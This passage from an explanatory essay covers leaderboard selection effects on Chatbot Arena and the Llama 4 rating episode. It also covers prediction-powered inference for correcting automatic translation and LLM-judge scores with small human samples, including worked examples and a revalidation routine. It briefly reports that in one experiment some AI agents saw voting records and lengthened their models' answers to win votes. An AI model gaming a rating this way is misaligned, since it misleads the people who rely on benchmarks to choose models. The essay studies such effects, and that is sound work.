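The size of the effect is harder to establish. The paper reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. In a real test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

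Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It pointed out that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their difference was statistical noise. It said the simulation drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. In Arena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical submissions gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as it had capacity for.

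A rough calculation supports the operator's figure. A rating based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Among 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each, the highest rating should be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the true one. With 1,000 votes each, the gap would be about 25 points. Chance alone can move a model past several close competitors, especially early on, but a 100-point gain would need real differences between the versions.

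Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes that distinction. A developer who tests ten versions may pick one that scored well by luck, or one that voters do prefer. New votes after release remove the effect of luck, and Arena argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to find the better version. Arena also promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's rating as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

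Fresh votes are a good answer to the problem of chance, but they can't remove a bias in the voters' taste. If visitors to the site prefer cheerful answers with many bullet points, a version tuned to write them will keep its high rating however many people vote. Its rating is then correct for that site but may be wrong for a hospital or a law firm. Something like this happened with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that the released version had "no tuning for that at all" and therefore ranked lower. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of the earlier rating would have received a different model from the one rated.

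Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on data from the site helps. When they raised its share of the training examples from 0 to 70 percent, their model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that an LLM judge rather than people decides the results on Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show how far a rating based on votes would rise. The ten-assistant experiment provides more direct evidence that developers can tune to votes, because some agents saw the voting records and made their models' answers longer.

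### Tuning a car to dB(A)

Carmakers who set a target in dB(A) face the same problem in principle, because the cheapest way to lower the reading may not be the best way to please passengers. Suppose a cabin has a broadband rush of air at 66 dB(A) and a motor whine at 60 dB(A), which together measure 67.0 dB(A). Better door seals lower the rush to 62 dB(A) but leave the whine unchanged. The total falls to 64.1 dB(A), which meets a target of 65, but the softer rush masks less of the whine. In NASA's cabin-noise experiments, tones added the equivalent of up to 5 dB to the annoyance. If the whine now adds that much, the cabin is as annoying as a tone-free one at 69.1 dB(A). If the whine added almost nothing before, the new seals have made the cabin more annoying even though it measures 2.9 dB lower.

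This example is invented. Genuit's two control devices were real, but they don't show that tuning to dB(A) made the quieter one sound worse.

Selection pressure is usually weaker on a vehicle noise measure than on an AI benchmark, because prototypes are expensive, while a language model developer can generate and score thousands of answers in the time it takes to fit one set of door seals. The best of six prototypes scores on average only 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If dB(A) accounts for 76 percent of the variation in preference, as it did in Callow's study of five cars, about three-quarters of the winner's apparent advantage reflects a real difference in preference. The share would be lower for six versions of one car, because they differ less from one another.

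Computer simulation narrows this difference. An engineer who has software search thousands of body designs for the lowest predicted dB(A) selects much harder, and the search may favor designs that score well because of errors in the simulation as well as in the filter. It could also repeatedly find designs that reduce broadband noise and expose a whine. Listeners would need to hear the winning designs to catch this, because few designs in a random sample would have the same fault.

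## How can a small panel correct a cheap score?

A panel can't listen to thousands of simulated cars or read every answer that a language model writes, but it can rate a random sample. If software scores all the outputs, a developer can use the panel's ratings to correct the automatic result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, because the automatic score is used to predict how people would rate an output. The name dates from 2023, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey researchers have long used equivalent methods to combine a small survey with readily available information about everyone else.

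### Correcting one system's lead over another

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi apply the method to pairs of translation systems. Systems A and B translate the same texts. For each text, d is the human rating of A's translation minus the rating of B's, and f is the same difference in the automatic metric's scores. People rate both translations of L texts, while U further texts get only automatic scores. The estimate of A's lead is

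lead = d̄ + λ × (f̄_unrated − f̄_rated)

Here d̄ is A's average lead in the human ratings. The two f̄ terms are A's average lead on the metric, first over the unrated texts and then over the rated ones. The weight λ sets how strongly the metric affects the result.

The term in brackets compares A's lead in metric scores on the rated texts with its lead on the rest. If the lead is larger on the rated texts, the sample probably happened to suit A, so the formula lowers the estimate of A's lead.

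The metric can be badly biased without biasing the estimate. If it overrates A by 10 points on every text, it adds 10 to both f̄ terms, and these errors cancel. The bias can also vary from text to text. As long as the rated texts are a random sample, both f̄ terms have the same expected value, so the bracket is zero on average. The estimate therefore has the same expected value as d̄, which is the lead people would find if they rated every text.

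The weight matters because it determines how much the estimate varies from one sample to another:

Var(lead) = Var(d)/L − 2λ Cov(d, f)/L + λ² Var(f) × (1/L + 1/U)

The first term is the variance with human ratings alone. The second is the gain from a metric that rises and falls with the ratings, and the third is the noise that the metric adds. Their sum is smallest when

λ = Cov(d, f) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(f)]

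With this weight, and with ρ for the correlation between d and f, the variance becomes

Var(lead) = Var(d)/L × [1 − ρ² × U/(L + U)]

A metric unrelated to the ratings gets a weight of 0, which leaves the human average unchanged. The weight also converts between scales, so people can rate from 0 to 100 while the metric runs from 0 to 1.

### An example with 200 rated texts

Suppose people rate both systems on 200 texts and the metric alone scores them on 2,000 more. The differences d and f both have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their correlation is 0.6. The best weight is 0.6/1.1, or 0.545. A leads by 3.0 points in the human ratings. On the metric, it leads by 7.0 points on the same 200 texts and by 5.0 on the other 2,000. The corrected lead is 3.0 + 0.545 × (5.0 − 7.0), or 1.9 points.

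| Method | A's lead | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People only, 200 texts | 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| Metric only, 2,200 texts | 5.2 | 4.3 to 6.0 |
| Corrected estimate | 1.9 | −0.4 to 4.2 |

The metric alone gives the narrowest interval, but it overstated A's lead by 4 points on the texts that people rated. The corrected estimate is more precise than the human ratings alone, but A's lead is no longer significant because part of it seems to have come from a sample that happened to favor A.

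The variance falls by 0.36 × 2,000/2,200, or about 33 percent. Without the metric, people would have to rate 200/(1 − 0.327), or about 297 texts, for the same precision. Scoring millions more texts automatically would raise that number only to about 312, because the remaining variance comes from the human sample.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on WMT data in which people had rated every translation. They repeatedly kept only 20 to 200 of the ratings and checked how often each method's 95 percent confidence interval contained the difference given by the full set. With GEMBA, an LLM judge, intervals based only on automatic scores contained it about 30 percent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

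### The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio

When automatic scores far outnumber human ratings, the formula above reduces to a simple rule: a metric saves a share ρ² of the ratings. Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems and call it the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio:

PPSR = average of [correlation between d and f]² over all pairs of systems

A ratio of 0.15 means that a developer needs about 15 percent fewer human ratings to reach the same precision. The table gives the ratios as percentages for six WMT datasets. MetricX and CometKiwi are learned metrics like COMET and BLEURT.

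| Dataset | MetricX | COMET | BLEURT | GEMBA | chrF | BLEU | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 10.2 | – | 2.7 | 1.3 | MetricX, 15.5 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5 | 10.2 | 6.9 | – | 2.0 | 1.4 | MetricX, 13.5 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 5.1 | – | 1.0 | 0.5 | COMET, 9.3 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 6.1 | 14.9 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 | CometKiwi, 18.6 |
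| Japanese–English, 2023 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 | CometKiwi-XXL, 10.1 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 4.3 | MetricX, 12.4 |

None of the metrics reduces the number of ratings needed by as much as 20 percent. MetricX's saving of 15.5 percent on the English–German data corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, so the 0.6 in the example was optimistic. With a correlation of 0.39, 200 rated texts and 2,000 unrated ones would give an estimate about as precise as 233 rated texts alone, rather than the 297 in the example.

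These figures are low even though the same metrics can correlate strongly with human ratings when researchers compare whole systems. On the Japanese–English data, BLEU's system-level correlation with human ratings is 0.94, but using it saves only 1.6 percent of the ratings. BLEU can identify the weaker systems in that data, but the correction depends on how well its scores match human ratings of single texts, and they match poorly.

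Pairwise accuracy and other agreement statistics measure how well a metric could replace the panel. The saving ratio assumes that the panel is kept and measures how much of the panel's work the metric can save. That saving is easier to weigh against the cost of running the metric. The ratio also doesn't penalise a metric for a bias that the correction removes. To check the ratio against real savings, Gao and colleagues counted how many ratings each metric saved when a test had to detect a true difference 80 percent of the time. Across metrics, these savings correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset.

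Because the ratio squares the correlation, a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one of the same size. For cars, a higher dB(A) reading usually goes with a lower rating. If the rated recordings happen to be louder than the rest, their average rating is probably too low, and a negative λ raises it. A metric that consistently gives higher scores to outputs people dislike is informative in the same way. But in the WMT data, the few metrics that ranked systems backwards were also nearly unrelated to the ratings of single texts, and saved less than 1 percent.

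Having people rate both systems on the same texts often saves a developer more ratings than using a metric does. In Gao and colleagues' data, using different texts would have raised the variance of the human-only comparison by 16 to 181 percent, so using the same texts saves about 14 to 64 percent of the ratings. That is more than the best metric saves on five of the six datasets.

### Using scores to choose the sample

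The automatic scores can also help the developer choose which outputs people rate. The developer sorts the outputs into ten groups by score, draws a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the ratings, weighting each group by its share of all outputs. This keeps the sample from containing too many high-scoring outputs by chance, as a purely random sample might.

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) on three sets of human preferences between answers, with ratings for a quarter of the items. Once they had sampled by score group, the best fixed correction of the kind described above reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00 to 5.27 percent. Sampling by group and correcting the average largely use the same information, so a developer who samples by group may not need the correction.

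More elaborate sampling can make estimates worse. Collecting fewer ratings where the judge is confident can give a poor average, because people may disagree a lot about those outputs. Some methods use a pilot round of ratings to decide where to collect more. For 18 of 19 question-answering systems, one such method beat a version of itself that chose items at random, but it beat simple sampling by score group for only four. Liu and colleagues also found that a smaller error for each system doesn't necessarily make it easier to pick the best one.

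### Unrepresentative samples, small samples and panel errors

The bracket in the formula is zero on average only if the rated outputs are representative of the rest. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) assumes that the rated and unrated items come from the same distribution. Suppose people rate only short answers because they take less time. Systems A and B are equally good, but the metric puts A ahead by 2 points on short answers and by 6 on long ones. If half the unrated answers are short and half are long, A's average metric lead on them is 4 points, so the bracket is 4 − 2 = 2. The human lead is 0, but with a weight of 0.545 the method reports a lead of 1.1 points. Rating more short answers would make this estimate look more certain without correcting the error.

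Websites that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next also break the usual assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered evaluation requires a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier preferences, and develops a ranking method for plans that do.

With few ratings, the weight itself is uncertain, because the developer has to estimate it from those ratings. Mani and colleagues worked out when this cancels the benefit. If ratings and scores follow bell curves and automatic scores are unlimited, the correction helps only when the correlation exceeds

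1/√(n − 2)

where n is the number of rated items. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 items and 0.07 for 200. By this rule, MetricX would help on the English–German data with as few as 9 rated texts, while BLEU would need about 80, and with fewer than that the developer would do better to ignore it.

The method also understates uncertainty in small samples when it uses the same ratings to set the weight and estimate the uncertainty. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with 20 rated texts, a standard test that should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so up to 12.3 percent of the time. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the two systems' roles on each text and recalculates the whole estimate, stayed close to 5 percent. Mani and colleagues analyse another remedy, which splits the ratings in half and uses each half to set the weight for the other.

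As a rule of thumb for small evaluations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software also makes no correction when there are fewer than 15 human ratings. None of the WMT metrics reaches a saving ratio of 0.2, although the ratio uses differences between two systems, which are usually harder to predict than single ratings. A saving of 15 percent might still be worthwhile for a developer with expensive raters, but probably not for someone with 30 ratings.

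Leaving out the correction is riskier. Arawjo found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is greatest when the judge and people agree almost perfectly. This is probably because a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks significant.

The correction estimates how the same kind of panel would rate all the outputs, so it can't remove the panel's own errors, such as overlooking factual mistakes. Gao and colleagues also don't treat disagreement between raters as a separate source of uncertainty.

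The method also corrects the inflated scores that a system gets when it is tuned to a metric, because the inflation affects rated and unrated outputs alike and cancels. If tuning has also weakened the metric's correlation with the ratings, the developer saves fewer ratings but still gets an unbiased result. The ratings have to come from the tuned system's own outputs, since an error measured on an earlier version may no longer apply.

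### When the judge is no better than the model

Leading models are the hardest to judge automatically, because the judge may be less capable than the model it assesses. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how misleading uncorrected scores can be in that case. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models X and Y give the same answers as the judge, except that X corrects 5 of its mistakes and Y corrects 15. X is therefore right on 85 questions and Y on 95. Marked against the judge's answers, however, X scores 95 and Y scores 85, because each correction counts as an error.

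A few correct verdicts can remove this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving is limited. They consider outputs that are simply right or wrong, or that win or lose a comparison. With ρ as the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, no unbiased method that relies on a random sample of true verdicts can make that sample worth more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

times its size. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the model is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most double the value of the sample, however many automatic verdicts the developer collects.

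Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human verdict is worth 1.8 verdicts without the judge. If the judge instead rejects 50 right answers and passes 50 wrong ones, ρ² is 0.20 and each human verdict is worth 1.25. The judge is correct 90 percent of the time in both cases. A judge that passed every answer would also be correct 90 percent of the time, but it would not reduce the number of human verdicts needed.

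In tests on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model judged a clearly weaker one. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

The limit is higher when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 8. A good set of software tests might be that accurate, but such accuracy is harder to reach on matters of taste. When two models each win half their comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, the judge must match people's choices about 85 percent of the time before each human vote is worth two. Even Popov and colleagues' professional linguists agreed with one another only 75 percent of the time.

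Dorner and colleagues point out that the result also applies when the cheap verdicts come from people. For example, a company could have many untrained reviewers assess contract clauses and a few lawyers check a random sample. If the reviewers are right less often than the model, their verdicts can at most double the value of the lawyers' work.

### A routine for revalidating a score

Vehicle engineers have learned to distrust a measure outside the conditions in which they tested it. Their practice and the statistical correction fit together in a routine like this:

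1. State the range of validity, as ISO does for its equal-loudness contours. For an automatic score, the statement should cover the kinds of request, the languages, the models and the range of quality on which people have checked it, and also the judge's exact instructions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), changing only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples shown to an LLM judge raised the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points, although the answers were the same.
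2. Decide how many ratings to collect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point lead when the differences have a standard deviation of 20, people must rate about 349 texts. Multiplying by 1 − ρ² gives the number needed with a metric and plenty of automatic scores, which is about 223 for a correlation of 0.6 and about 295 for a metric that saves 15.5 percent.
3. Draw the sample at random from the outputs that matter, within score groups if possible. A law firm should sample answers to its own clients' questions. Raters should see both systems' answers to the same request without knowing which system wrote which.
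4. Report the automatic result, the human result and the corrected result together. The gap between the first two is an estimate of the metric's bias.
5. Retest on each new class of system. The impact measure designed for cars, for example, fell short on some light trucks. For AI outputs, a new language, a new way of training models or a new judge calls for fresh ratings, and so does any sign that developers have tuned to the score. If the bias or the correlation has changed, the old range of validity no longer holds.
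6. Keep the items on which panel and score disagree most, and have experienced reviewers describe what the score missed.

Some of these disagreements will come from careless ratings, so a second group should rate the items again before anyone changes the metric. If the disagreement persists and the reviewers keep mentioning the same fault, developers can try to measure it, as Toyota's engineers did with the roughness of a seat's vibration. They then need new outputs to test the revised metric. The saved items are useful for checking that later versions don't bring the fault back, but they should stay out of the random sample, because the metric's worst mistakes would make its usual error look much larger than it is.
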